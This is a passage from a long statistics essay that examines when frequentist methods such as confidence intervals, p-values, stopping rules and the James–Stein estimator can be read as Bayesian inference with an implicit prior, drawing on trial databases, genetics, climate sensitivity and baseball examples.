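Steinhardt acknowledged this in the essay, noting that other measures of error lead to other ways of updating. The coincidence helps both sides, because it shows that a celebrated prior-free method has a Bayesian core and that Bayes' theorem has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior being true. Textbooks usually justify Bayesian forecasting by supposing that one of the hypotheses generated the data, but the bound holds even when all of them are wrong. That may explain much of the success of Bayesian methods, since nobody's prior describes the world accurately.

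With other losses the Bayesian reading gets strange. Suppose each race has two horses, and an adviser loses 1 for naming the wrong one. The method multiplies an adviser's weight by e^(−η) after each mistake, as would a Bayesian who thought that the one good adviser was right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−η)). For a billion advisers and 10,000 races, that probability is 53.2%. For a million races it is 50.3%. So how good the Bayesian assumes the adviser is depends on how many races you plan to bet on, just as the Beta prior depended on the size of the survey. And a Bayesian with these weights would back the horse with more weight behind it, whereas the method picks at random.

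Wald's theorem still applies, because the races can go in only finitely many ways. For any strategy, some Bayes rule does at least as well on every possible history. But that rule's prior is a distribution over about 2^(10¹³) records of which adviser was right in which race, and the guarantee holds without anyone knowing it. The three-line proof above is a much better explanation of why the method works.

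### Ideal reasoners and real ones

In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo criticizes the appeal to unlimited computing power. He asks the reader to imagine Blockhead, a machine invented by the philosopher Ned Block that consists of one gigantic lookup table. If the table listed the best action for every possible input over the next million years, Blockhead would behave perfectly but teach us nothing about thinking, because it doesn't think. Ngo argues that an ideal Bayesian is similar. It has to simulate every universe that could exist to include the truth among its hypotheses, which differs from reasoning with a limited brain.

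Ngo then has a literal-minded character try to imitate an ideal Bayesian, which never reconsiders old evidence because it drew all the consequences at the time. It considers every far-fetched hypothesis, and it gains nothing from predicting in advance because it can update just as well afterwards. Copying any of these behaviors would be bad for a person, and the character's Bayesian friend has to appeal to common sense every time. Ngo concludes that the useful habits people associate with Bayes, such as starting from base rates, should be judged on their own merits.

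Commenters again answered with the Carnot engine analogy, and one said that a framework with a record of producing useful tools deserves credit for the next one. Ngo replied that the record is in dispute, because people may have found the tools first and fitted them to the framework afterwards. That seems to have happened with AIC, since Akaike had the formula first and the prior came from working backwards from it.

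One comment under Ngo's essay describes a case where looking for the implicit prior helped improve a tool. The writer had worked on a large company's spelling and grammar checker, whose code was scattered over many files and which nobody fully understood any more. The writer recognized that it had to be combining a prior with evidence, and reconstructed the formula. The evidence for a word and the evidence against it had different exponents, both fitted to data. Bayes' theorem gives no reason for them to differ, so the writer looked into how they were fitted and found that the company's test data overlapped with its training data. After the team fixed this and made the two exponents equal, the checker improved considerably, although the common exponent still wasn't 1, the value a strict reading of the theorem requires.

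## Confidence intervals and p-values

Most published science reports uncertainty as a confidence interval or a p-value. Jerzy Neyman devised the confidence interval in the 1930s so that researchers could do without a prior. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, whatever that value is. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if a null hypothesis, usually that some effect is zero, were true.

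Suppose a trial estimates a treatment effect as X = 0.5, with a standard error of s = 0.2, so X is normally distributed around the true effect θ with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval is X ± 1.96s, which runs from 0.11 to 0.89. The estimate is 2.5 standard errors above zero, and this ratio, X/s, is called the z statistic. The one-sided p-value, which counts only results at least this far above zero, is 0.006. The two-sided p-value, which also counts results at least this far below zero, is 0.012.

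Neither figure is a probability about θ. The 95% is how often the procedure produces an interval that contains θ. Once the procedure has produced the interval from 0.11 to 0.89, the true effect is either inside it or not. Stephens thinks it is then impossible to say what one particular interval means. Almost everyone who uses such an interval thinks θ has a 95% chance of being inside it, which statistics teachers mark as a mistake.

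### Weighing a potato

Reading a confidence interval or p-value as a probability about the true effect θ is justified here if we assume a flat prior. The likelihood is proportional to exp(−(X − θ)²/2s²), which depends on X and θ only through the square of their difference. The bell curve that describes how X varies around a fixed θ therefore also gives the likelihood of each θ for a fixed X. With a flat prior, the posterior is this same curve, a normal distribution centred on 0.5 with standard deviation 0.2. It puts 95% of its probability between 0.11 and 0.89, and 0.6% below zero. So the confidence interval is also a 95% posterior interval, and the one-sided p-value is the posterior probability that the true effect has the opposite sign from the estimate.

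Nobody holds a flat prior, and Savage showed in a 1959 lecture, published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), that nobody needs to. Suppose you hold a potato and want to know its weight. You could not draw your prior precisely, but if someone told you that the potato weighs either 146 or 147 grams, you would bet on the two at nearly even odds. So your prior changes by at most a few per cent over any 10 grams between, say, 100 and 300. You would also agree that your prior at any weight is less than a thousand times its lowest value in that range.

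A good balance with a standard error of 1 gram now reads 174.3 grams. Within 5 grams of the reading, your prior is almost level. Less than a millionth of the normal curve's area lies further out, so even a prior a thousand times higher there would add less than 0.1% to the posterior. Your posterior is therefore very nearly normal around 174.3 with standard deviation 1, a conclusion Savage hoped the audience would find "not ridiculous but true".

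The argument fails if you weighed what is probably the same potato yesterday, because your prior then has a sharp peak. Stephens points out that researchers who test whether an effect is zero also have a prior with a peak at or near zero, because they think the effect might be zero or close to it. Among priors that are symmetric around zero and fall away on both sides, the flat one gives the lowest probability that the estimate has the wrong sign, so the p-value is the most optimistic figure that any such prior allows.

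### Ranking by p-value

P-values are also used to rank results. In a genome-wide association study, geneticists test a very large number of genetic variants for a link with a trait such as cholesterol level, then rank them by p-value, smallest first. The statistician Jon Wakefield worked out which prior would lead a Bayesian to the same ranking, and Stephens explains the result.

If every variant is equally likely beforehand to have no effect, a Bayesian ranks the variants by their Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none. If the real effects follow a normal distribution around zero with variance W, it equals

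√(s² / (s² + W)) × exp(½ z² W / (s² + W)).

(Stephens's paper has a stray minus sign in the exponent.) If W is the same multiple of s² for every variant, s cancels out and the Bayes factor depends only on z, so p-values and Bayes factors rank the variants the same way. Otherwise, the rankings can differ. For example, the estimate of 0.5 with standard error 0.2 has a z statistic of 2.5, while an estimate of 0.12 with standard error 0.05 has a z statistic of 2.4, so the noisier estimate has the smaller p-value. But if real effects are typically around 0.1, so that W is 0.01 for both, the Bayes factors are 1.7 and 4.5, which reverses the ranking. The estimate of 0.5 is far larger than typical effects, so it is probably mostly noise.

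Ranking by p-value therefore assumes that effects measured with larger error tend to be larger, in exact proportion. In genetics this is sometimes reasonable. When every variant is measured in the same n people, the standard error is about 1/√(n f(1 − f)), where f is the frequency of the rarer version of the gene. The standard error is five times as large when f is 1% as when it is 50%. Rare variants may well have larger effects, because natural selection tends to keep harmful variants with large effects rare. Stephens cites some data in support.

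The assumption that effects scale with standard errors is much less plausible when variants are measured in different numbers of people. A variant measured in a quarter as many people has twice the standard error, but that doesn't make its effect on cholesterol twice as large. Geneticists also infer unmeasured genotypes from neighbouring ones, which is called imputation. Variants that are hard to impute have larger errors, but there is no good reason to expect them to have larger effects. Testing several traits at once involves a similar assumption. The standard likelihood-ratio test ranks variants in the same order as a Bayesian who expects a variant's effects on two traits to have the same correlation as the measurement errors.

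### The record of 23,551 trials

A literally flat prior is absurd for medical treatments. If patients' outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 1, a treatment that shifted the average by 3 would be extraordinary. Yet a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation above 4.45 makes effects larger than 3 in either direction more likely than smaller ones, and a flat prior is the limit as that standard deviation goes to infinity. Savage could reply that only the prior near the data matters. We can now check against records whether real effects are spread evenly enough there.

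In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) extracted the main result of each of more than 23,000 randomized controlled trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. A trial's z statistic is the ratio of the true effect to the standard error, plus random noise with variance 1. Subtracting 1 from the variance of the z statistics across trials therefore gives the variance of the true ratios. To allow for a non-normal distribution, they modelled the z statistics as a mixture of four normal distributions centred on zero and subtracted 1 from the variance of each.

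*A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 23,551 trials. The ratio of the true effect to its standard error comes from distributions with standard deviations of 0.61 and 1.42 in 63% of the trials, 2.16 in 30%, and 5.64 in 7%. Researchers who plan a trial with 90% power, or a 90% chance of a significant result, assume a ratio of 3.2. The median power in the database was 13%. According to the 2020 paper, this doesn't make the planning wrong, because researchers choose a sample size that would detect a worthwhile effect, and many treatments turn out not to have one.

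This distribution is far from flat. If it replaces the flat prior in the example, the best estimate of the effect falls from 0.5 to about 0.34. The probability that the estimate has the wrong sign rises from 0.6% to 2.8%, and the probability that the interval from 0.11 to 0.89 contains the true effect falls from 95% to about 88%. Half of all trials with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 overestimated the effect by at least 56%, and a quarter by at least 181%. An exact repetition of such a trial would have a 37% chance of reaching significance again.

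Neyman's guarantee still holds, since 95% of the intervals across all the trials contain the true effect. But the share is 97% among the trials with p-values above 0.05, which make up 71% of the total, and 89% among the significant ones, which are the ones people read about. *Understanding p values* (2024), a blog post by a coauthor of the 2023 paper, treats the classical reading and the new one as equally valid. The classical reading assumes the null hypothesis, while the new one averages over a population of real effects.

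The flat prior fits some fields worse than others. In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, van Zwet and Gelman (2020) estimated the distribution from two smaller collections, 86 replications of psychology experiments and 178 late-stage drug trials against a placebo. Based on the psychology data, an estimate that only just reaches significance, at z = 1.96, should be divided by 1.7 and has a 9% chance of having the wrong sign. Based on the drug trials, it should be divided by 1.15 and the chance is about 3%, close to the 2.5% under the flat prior. Companies rarely pay for a large trial of a drug that hasn't already shown some promise, so the usual reading of a confidence interval does little harm in those trials.

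Selective publication could distort all these estimates if trials with disappointing results never reached the database. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reanalyzed the same 23,551 results with a method that allows for selective reporting. Its estimates were compatible with no selective reporting, but also with a moderate amount.

Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn expected both frequentists and Bayesians to raise a more basic objection to using such a prior for one trial. A frequentist may not see why thousands of unrelated trials should affect the analysis of this one, and a Bayesian may know much more about the drug than that someone once tested it. Van Zwet and colleagues offer the method as an addition to other analyses, not a replacement. That seems right for a new antibiotic with a known mechanism, but when a reader knows only the trial's result,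 the database average is surely better than the flat prior.

Like Wakefield's prior, the new one has the odd property that the prior for the effect gets narrower as the trial gets larger, because it is a prior for the ratio of effect to standard error. Van Zwet and Gelman show that if this ratio has a normal prior with standard deviation 1, the estimate is always half of what was observed, even in a trial with a million patients. A prior with heavier tails avoids this, because the shrinkage then fades as z grows. The prior still depends on the sample size, as the one behind the minimax survey estimate did, but the dependence is easier to defend here. Researchers usually choose a sample just large enough to detect the effect they expect, so a small standard error is a sign that they expected a small effect.

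Low power can also mislead people in the opposite direction. *How not to turn power on its head* (2026) criticizes the idea that a test provides poor evidence of effects that it had little power to detect. In the example, the trial had only about a 7% chance of a significant positive result if the true effect was 0.1. But an effect of 0.1 would produce an estimate of 0.5 or more only 2.3% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the effect is larger. This conclusion is weaker under the Cochrane prior but still holds, with a probability of about 10% that the effect is 0.1 or less.

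### Priors hidden in climate estimates

The effect of a flat prior also depends on the scale on which it is flat. This matters for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming expected if carbon dioxide doubled. Several groups had estimated it by drawing random values for each measured quantity from a bell curve around its estimate and computing the sensitivity from each set of draws. In *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, Annan and Hargreaves (2020) asked which priors would reproduce the published results.

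The paper introduces the problem with a stopwatch that has an error of about 0.25 seconds. A colleague drops a stone from head height and the watch reads 0.6 seconds, as expected for a man 1.75 metres tall. If we assume the true time follows a bell curve centred on the reading, there is a 16% chance that he is shorter than 60 centimetres and a 16% chance that he is taller than 3.5 metres. (The paper says 4.5, but its formula gives 3.5.) With a sensible prior for men's heights, the measurement adds almost nothing to what we already knew.

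Some studies estimate climate sensitivity by comparing the last ice age with the present. They estimate that the planet was about 5 ± 1.5 °C colder and that the forcing, the reduction in its energy supply caused by ice sheets and lower greenhouse gas levels, was about 9 ± 2 watts per square metre. The sensitivity is then 3.7 times the cooling divided by the forcing. Bayes' theorem gives the published answer only if the prior on the cooling is flat and independent of the forcing. This amounts to believing that the climate is more sensitive if the forcing was smaller. Annan and Hargreaves doubt that anyone would choose such a prior on purpose, and they say they didn't when they used the method in 2006.

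They then reran three kinds of study with explicit priors. One prior was flat in the sensitivity, and another was flat in the feedback parameter, which is 3.7 divided by the sensitivity. The third was a half-Cauchy distribution, which favours low sensitivities but has a long tail of high ones. The table gives the 5th to 95th percentile ranges in °C.

| Evidence | Published method | Flat in sensitivity | Flat in feedback | Half-Cauchy |
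|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last ice age | 1.0–3.8 | 1.0–4.2 | 0.5–3.0 | 1.0–3.8 |
| Warming since the 19th century | 1.1–4.5 | 1.2–6.3 | 1.0–3.1 | 1.1–5.0 |
| Year-to-year variation | 1.1–3.2 | 1.2–6.9 | 1.1–3.2 | 1.2–5.2 |

A flat prior on the feedback gives a sensitivity of 4 °C only a quarter of the density it gives 2 °C. With the year-to-year data, switching to a flat prior on the sensitivity raises the upper limit from 3.2 to 6.9 °C, a difference that would matter to anyone planning sea defences. The scientists who first used those data had acknowledged their flat prior on the feedback. A flat prior on the sensitivity also needs a cutoff, here 10 °C, and raising the cutoff would raise the upper limits.

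The informal method did reasonably well for the ice age, giving almost exactly the same result as the half-Cauchy prior, but Annan and Hargreaves regard this as a coincidence. The Bayesian reading was useful here in a way it wasn't for the potato, because it exposed an assumption that affects the answer and that several of the researchers didn't know they were making.

### Where no prior will do

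Every method so far has had some prior, however odd, but Dennis Lindley proved in 1958 that this holds only for certain models. Suppose the data reduce to one number x, and let F(x|θ) be the probability of a value no larger than x when the parameter is θ. For p-values to be posterior probabilities, as they were for the normal measurement, the posterior probability that the parameter lies below θ must equal 1 − F(x|θ) for every x and θ.

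The posterior density is then −∂F/∂θ. By Bayes' theorem it is also the prior density π(θ) times the likelihood ∂F/∂x, divided by m(x), the overall probability density of x. Hence

−(∂F/∂θ) / (∂F/∂x) = π(θ) / m(x).

The left side depends only on the model, and it must equal a function of θ divided by a function of x. This happens only if F depends on x and θ through a difference u(x) − τ(θ), which means that, after a suitable change of scale, changing the parameter shifts the distribution without altering its shape. The prior is then flat in τ. The normal measurement already has this form. Waiting times with an unknown average have it on a logarithmic scale, with a prior that is flat in the logarithm of the average.

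Many models don't meet this condition. For a normally distributed measurement, it can hold only if the standard deviation is constant or changes linearly with θ. Annan and Hargreaves warn that climate data may not meet it, since natural variations in temperature are part of the error and may depend on how sensitive the climate is. If so, no flat prior can justify the informal method.

The problem is worse when the interval ignores part of the data. Jaynes imagined a device protected by a chemical that runs out at an unknown time θ. Nothing fails before θ, and afterwards failures follow an exponential law with an average delay of 1. VanderPlas (2014), in *Frequentism and Bayesianism*, works through an example with three failures, at times 10, 12 and 15. Since the first failure is at 10, θ cannot be more than 10.

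The average failure time is θ + 1, so the sample average minus 1 is an unbiased estimate of θ, here 11.3. The exact 95% confidence interval based on it runs from 10.2 to 12.2. Given these data, every value in that interval has zero likelihood and is therefore impossible. The method is still correct, and simulations confirm that 95% of such intervals contain the true value, but this one is clearly among the 5% that don't. No prior can reproduce it as a posterior statement, because the posterior probability of a value with zero likelihood is also zero. A flat prior gives the interval from 9.0 to 10.0.

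VanderPlas notes that a frequentist can do better too. The likelihood depends on the data only through the earliest failure, and the gap between θ and that failure is less than 1.0 in 95% of samples. This gives a confidence interval from 9.0 to 10.0, which matches the Bayesian one, as Lindley's theorem would suggest when the interval uses the right summary of the data. The example is a strong argument against assuming that every correct 95% confidence interval has a 95% probability of containing θ. It is a weaker argument against frequentist methods, since a competent frequentist would not have used the average.

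Savage discussed a related case, in which observations are uniformly distributed over an interval of length 1 whose midpoint is unknown. The midpoint lies between two observations half the time, so the interval from the smaller to the larger is a 50% confidence interval. But if they are more than 0.5 apart, the midpoint is certainly between them, and if they are 0.1 apart, the chance is only 11%. Statisticians call a group of samples a relevant subset if it can be identified from the data and the stated coverage is wrong within it. Savage remarked that such subsets should trouble frequentists by their own standards, because someone who kept offering bets at the stated odds on samples from one would lose money in the long run.

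In 1963 Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen found relevant subsets even for Student's interval, the standard interval for an average when the standard deviation is also unknown. With two observations, Student's 50% interval again runs from the smaller to the larger. Among samples in which the sum of the two, ignoring its sign, is at most 1.5 times the difference between them, the interval contains the true average at least about 64% of the time, whatever the true average and standard deviation are. It must therefore contain the true average less than 50% of the time in the remaining samples. Measuring both observations from any other number fixed in advance, instead of from zero, gives another such group.

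Student's interval corresponds to a prior that is flat in the average and in the logarithm of the standard deviation. Under that prior, each interval has a posterior probability of exactly 50%. If the prior were a proper distribution, the intervals in any recognizable group of samples would contain the true value 50% of the time, averaged over the prior. But in one such group they contain it at least 64% of the time whatever the true average and standard deviation are, so the average can't be 50%. No proper prior can therefore produce Student's interval, and the 50% posterior probability from the improper prior doesn't match how often the intervals in that group contain the true value.

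### When to stop

Jaynes describes two medical researchers who each see 70 cures among 100 patients. They have the same likelihood but get different p-values. The first fixed the sample size in advance. The result is about two standard errors above a cure rate of 60%, and the one-sided p-value is 0.025. The second might have stopped the trial earlier, so the extreme results include those that would have ended it at any earlier point, and the p-value is larger.

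Savage used an example about flies to show that a p-value depends on when the experimenter planned to stop counting. Suppose 6 flies out of 100 have red eyes, and a theory predicts 10%. The one-sided p-value is 0.117 if the plan was to count 100 flies, but 0.061 if it was to count until the sixth red-eyed fly turned up. The data are the same either way, and Savage thought the experimenter's intentions were plainly not evidence about the flies. On this view, a significance level is a poor measure of evidence.

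Frequentists reply that the p-value was never meant to measure evidence apart from the procedure that produced it. They want to limit how often a procedure leads to error, which depends heavily on the stopping rule. Someone who tests a true null hypothesis at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data will reject it about 19% of the time, and someone who never stops testing is certain to reject it eventually. Savage accepted this arithmetic but denied that it made the persistent experimenter's data worthless. *The ASA p-value statement 10 years on* (2026) defends thresholds fixed in advance, arguing that a claim has not been tested unless some outcomes would have counted against it.

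Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, give a more general reason for wanting such guarantees. An interval that contains the true value 95% of the time, whatever that value is, also does so on average over any distribution of true values. A Bayesian interval is sure to do so only if the analyst's prior matches that distribution. They observe that psychologists mostly use default priors that nobody believes, and propose widening Bayesian intervals until the guarantee holds for every value. The argument seems right for routine work, where the analyst has no prior they actually believe. It doesn't help a reader faced with a confidence interval that contains only impossible values.

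The conflict over stopping also arises partly from the flat prior, under which repeated checks raise the rate of false alarms, as in the online product tests. A Bayesian who gives the null hypothesis a nonzero probability is better protected against them. If the null is true, the Bayes factor against it averages 1 over repeated experiments, and no stopping rule can raise that average. The Bayes factor can therefore reach 20 in at most one experiment in twenty, however long the experimenter continues. For the 70 cures, suppose one hypothesis is that the cure rate is exactly 60%, and the other spreads its probability evenly from 60% to 100%. The data then favour a higher rate by only about 2.4 to 1, whichever researcher collected them.

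## The James–Stein estimator

Van Zwet and colleagues expected some readers to ask why thousands of unrelated trials should change the estimate from one trial. Charles Stein found a reason in 1956 that involves no prior.

Suppose we have p independent measurements, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around its own unknown mean, and we want to estimate all p means. The obvious estimate of each mean is its own measurement. If we add up the squared errors, this method has a total risk of exactly p, because each measurement contributes its variance of 1. Stein showed that with three or more means, some other estimator has a lower total risk whatever the true means are. In 1961 Willard James and Stein published a simple one, which multiplies every measurement by

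1 − (p − 2) / ΣX²,

where ΣX² is the sum of the squared measurements.

For example, suppose five treatments have estimated effects of 3, 1, 1, −1 and 0, in units of their standard error. The squares add up to 12, so the multiplier is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75, and the new estimates are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75, −0.75 and 0. If Σθ² is the sum of the squared true means, the total risk is at most

p − (p − 2)² / (p − 2 + Σθ²),

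a bound given by Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*. If all five true effects are zero, the risk is 2 instead of 5. If their squares add up to 7, it is at most 4.1, and if they add up to 1,000, at most 4.991. The saving shrinks as the true effects get larger, but it never disappears.

### Why it works without a prior

Stein later found a short proof. At any point x, the slope of a bell curve centred on θ is −(x − θ) times its height. Integration by parts then shows that the average of (X − θ)g(X) equals the average slope of g, for any reasonably smooth function g. Now subtract a correction gᵢ from each measurement. The squared error becomes

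(Xᵢ − θᵢ)² − 2(Xᵢ − θᵢ)gᵢ + gᵢ².

The first term averages 1. The identity replaces the middle term with −2 times the slope of gᵢ, which does not involve the unknown θᵢ. For the James–Stein correction, gᵢ = (p − 2)Xᵢ/ΣX², the slopes and the squares gᵢ² each add up to (p − 2)²/ΣX². The total risk is therefore p minus (p − 2)² times the average of 1/ΣX², which is always less than p.

Brandwein and Strawderman (2012) give a more intuitive explanation, also without a prior. Noise makes the measurements more spread out than the true means, so ΣX² is on average Σθ² + p. The best single constant to multiply every measurement by is 1 − p/(Σθ² + p). Estimating the unknown denominator with ΣX² gives the James–Stein formula with p in place of p − 2.

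### Efron and Morris's reading

Efron and Morris derived the formula from a prior instead. Suppose the true means come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance A. The posterior mean then shrinks each measurement by the fraction 1/(A + 1), just as in ridge regression. Someone who doesn't know A can estimate this fraction from the measurements. Each measurement varies because of both the prior and the noise, so it is normal with variance A + 1, and ΣX² is A + 1 times a chi-square variable, the sum of p squared standard normal variables. The reciprocal of the chi-square variable averages 1/(p − 2). So (p − 2)/ΣX² is an unbiased estimate of 1/(A + 1), and putting it in the posterior mean gives the James–Stein estimator. With only one or two means, the average of the reciprocal is infinite and the derivation fails.

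For the five treatments, the estimated fraction is 0.25, which corresponds to A = 3. If A really is 3, the average squared error per treatment is 1 for the raw measurements, 0.85 for the James–Stein estimator, and 0.75 for a Bayesian who knows A. In general, the James–Stein estimator achieves (p − 2)/p of the Bayesian's reduction in error, which is 60% with five means and 98% with a hundred.

### Eighteen baseball players

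Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 major league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. From those at bats alone, they forecast each player's batting average, the share of at bats that end in a hit, for the rest of the season. They transformed the averages so that each had a standard deviation close to 1, and shrank them towards the players' common average instead of zero, an idea they credit to Dennis Lindley. Because the common average is itself an estimate, the constant is p − 3.

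The estimated fraction was 0.791, so each forecast kept about a fifth of the player's distance from the average. The early averages had a total squared error of 17.56, compared with 5.01 for the shrunken forecasts. The shrunken forecasts were closer for 15 of the 18 players. Stein's risk formula, adjusted for the estimated centre, would have predicted a total of 18 − 15 × 0.791 = 6.1 from the early data alone.

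One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was unusually good. He hit .400 in his first 45 at bats. The formula forecast .290 for the rest of the season, and he hit .346. The guarantee covers only the total error. For a single mean, the risk can be about p/4 times the risk of using its own measurement, where p is the number of means. With 18 players, the worst case is 4.6 times.

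Efron and Morris therefore also tried a version that moves no estimate by more than 0.68 standard deviations. It forecast .351 for Clemente, cut the worst case to 1.52 and kept 80% of the expected reduction in error, although its total error on these 18 players was somewhat higher. A Bayesian would say the prior was wrong for Clemente, because his record in earlier years already set him apart from the group.

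### What the reading added

Suppose the five estimates had been 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Then ΣX² is 2, the multiplier is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, and the formula flips the signs of the nonzero estimates. The signs flip whenever ΣX² is below 3, which happens in 30% of experiments when all five true effects are zero. Here the formula has estimated 1/(A + 1) as 1.5, which makes the prior variance A equal to −1/3. Stephens points out that requiring A to be at least zero fixes this and leads to the positive-part estimator, which replaces a negative multiplier with zero. When all five effects are zero, this lowers the total risk from 2 to 1.4.

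However, the correction didn't depend on the Bayesian reading. Alvin Baranchik had proved in 1964 that it improves on James–Stein, and *Excess Optimism* (2016) reaches almost the same estimator without a prior, by choosing the amount of shrinkage with the lowest unbiased estimate of risk.

The reading is more useful for predicting how much shrinkage will help. At a 1972 meeting the statistician John Tukey said the savings would not exceed 10% in practice. The average saving is (p − 2)/p × 1/(A + 1), so with many means Tukey is right if A is above 9, which means the standard deviation of the true means is more than three times that of the noise. For the baseball players A was only about 0.26. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) likewise finds little justification for shrinking when the observations are spread widely compared with the noise.

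This also makes the result less paradoxical. The blog post *Stein's Paradox* calls the Bayesian explanation "a bit misleading", because it suggests that we shrink means together since we expect them to be similar, while the guarantee also holds for unrelated quantities. For example, suppose we combine three measurements from earlier sections, each in units of its own standard error: Savage's potato at 174.3, the falling stone at 2.4 and the treatment effect at 2.5. Their squares add up to about 30,400, so the formula changes the estimate of the potato's weight by 0.006 grams and reduces the total risk by roughly a thousandth of one per cent. The estimator is thus an improvement even if the means have nothing in common, but the improvement is large enough to matter only if they lie fairly close to the point we shrink towards.

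The prior also suggests how much to shrink each estimate when some are noisier than others. Efron and Morris had estimates of how far the rate of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, departed from the expected rate in 36 cities in El Salvador. The highest was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and the second was 21% above, with a standard error of 4. Under a common prior for all the cities, estimates with larger standard errors shrink more. The first estimate fell to 3.5%, which put that city twelfth, while the second fell only to 19%. The simplest extension of James–Stein to unequal noise instead shrinks every estimate by the same proportion. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (2008), which tested estimators on baseball players with different numbers of at bats, notes that this extension need not predict best, even though the original estimator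 is minimax.

Stephens also notes that the estimator should do well when the true means are roughly normal, and that other priors can do better when they are not. Suppose 98 of 100 true means are zero and the other two are 10. James–Stein shrinks every measurement by about a third, so its total risk is about 68, against 100 for the raw measurements. Keeping every measurement above 5 and setting the rest to zero would have a risk of about 2. A prior with most of its probability near zero and a long thin tail behaves much like that rule, and with enough measurements one can estimate its shape, as Stephens's method in *False discovery rates* does. Recovering the distribution of true effects from noisy measurements is difficult, but the method assumes that the distribution has a single peak, which makes the estimate more reliable.

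### Tweedie's formula

It is possible to calculate a posterior mean without estimating the prior at all. Let m(x) be the density of the measurements over the whole collection, which is the average, over the prior, of bell curves centred on the true means. The slope of each bell curve at x is (θ − x) times its height. Averaging over the prior, the slope of m at x is therefore m(x) times the difference between the posterior mean and x. Dividing by m(x) gives

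posterior mean = x + slope of log m at x.

The right-hand side depends only on the distribution of the measurements, which we can estimate from a histogram. With a normal prior, log m is −x²/(2(A + 1)) plus a constant, and the formula again gives shrinkage by 1/(A + 1).

Suppose a genetic study finds 500 variants with z statistics between 2.8 and 3.0 and 400 between 3.0 and 3.2. If m is the density of the z statistics, the slope of log m at z = 3 is about log(400/500)/0.2 = −1.1. Adding this slope to z gives an estimated true value of 1.9. The estimate is below 3 because more of the variants near z = 3 have smaller effects and upward noise than larger effects and downward noise. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes using this formula to correct the overestimates that come from selecting the largest results.

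The formula also implies that a posterior mean can't have a corner, because an average of bell curves is smooth whatever the prior. The positive-part estimator has a corner, so no prior, proper or improper, can produce it. If the first of five measurements is t and the others are zero, its estimate of the first mean is zero until t reaches √3, or about 1.73, and then t − 3/t, so the slope jumps from 0 to 2. One can still write the estimator as x plus the slope of the logarithm of some function, but *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (2012) notes that this function plays only "the formal role of a marginal".

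Lawrence Brown's 1971 work implies that the positive-part James–Stein estimator is inadmissible because it is not smooth enough. *Improving on the James-Stein Positive-Part Estimator* (Shao and Strawderman, 1994) gave the first explicit improvement 23 years later. The standard method is to find an estimator whose unbiased estimate of risk is always lower, but results from 1988 imply that no such estimator exists here.

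The improvement is tiny. In *Shrinkage Efficiency Bounds*, Hansen (2015) calculated the lowest risk that a broad class of minimax shrinkage estimators can reach for each set of true means. The table shows the maximum amount by which each estimator's risk exceeds that bound.

| Estimator | Prior | 3 means | 5 means | 10 means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James–Stein | none | 1.113 | 1.637 | 1.920 |
| Positive part | none | 0.716 | 1.037 | 1.178 |
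| Shao–Strawderman | none | 0.715 | 1.037 | 1.178 |
| Stein's prior | improper | 1.113 | 1.637 | 1.920 |
| Strawderman's prior (1971) | proper from 5 means | 0.501 | 0.772 | 1.121 |
| Smallest possible | | 0.297 | 0.600 | 0.907 |

Hansen calls the gain "quantitatively negligible", so the positive-part estimator loses almost nothing by being inadmissible. Strawderman's prior does noticeably better, which counts in favour of having a prior. But Hansen chose the prior's adjustable constant to minimise the largest excess, so the constant does not reflect anybody's beliefs about the means.

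### Is an estimated prior a prior?

Estimating A from the measurements means choosing the prior after seeing the data, which isn't coherent. Lindley, whose idea had improved the baseball forecasts, remarked that nobody is less Bayesian than an empirical Bayesian. The objection matters in practice when there are few means. If five measurements are 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, the positive-part method sets A to zero. The posterior variance is then also zero, which amounts to certainty that all five effects are exactly zero, and five noisy measurements can't justify that certainty.

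Lindley's own remedy was a hierarchical model, which gives A a prior too and updates both A and the true means by Bayes' theorem. Carl Morris observed that the James–Stein estimator seems to come from such a model if A is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 upwards. Fuentes and Casella (2011), in *Discussion of "Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization"*, show that this derivation is invalid, because negative variances give the true means infinite weight. They cite a 1971 proof that no prior, even an improper one, yields the estimator.

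If A is equally likely to be anywhere from zero upwards, the calculation is sound. The resulting prior, which Stein suggested, gives each set of true means a weight of 1/distance^(p − 2), where distance is measured from zero. In the original example, where ΣX² = 12, the estimator based on this prior multiplies the estimates by 0.757, compared with 0.75 for James–Stein. When ΣX² = 2, it multiplies them by 0.47, while James–Stein uses −0.5 and the positive-part version uses zero. Tatsuya Kubokawa proved in 1991 that this estimator has lower risk than James–Stein except when all the true means are zero, where their risks are equal. The positive-part version does better than both when all the true means are zero. *Necessary Conditions for Dominating the James-Stein Estimator* (Maruyama and Strawderman, 2005) described finding an admissible estimator that beats the positive-part version everywhere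 as a long-standing open problem.

The universal claim does fairly well here. A method with a prior outperforms the one without, and empirical Bayes looks like an approximation to the hierarchical calculation that improves as the number of means grows. But James–Stein can also be improved without a prior. Maruyama and Takemura (2025), in *A new perspective on dominating the James–Stein estimator*, prove that adding 1 to ΣX² in the formula is enough.

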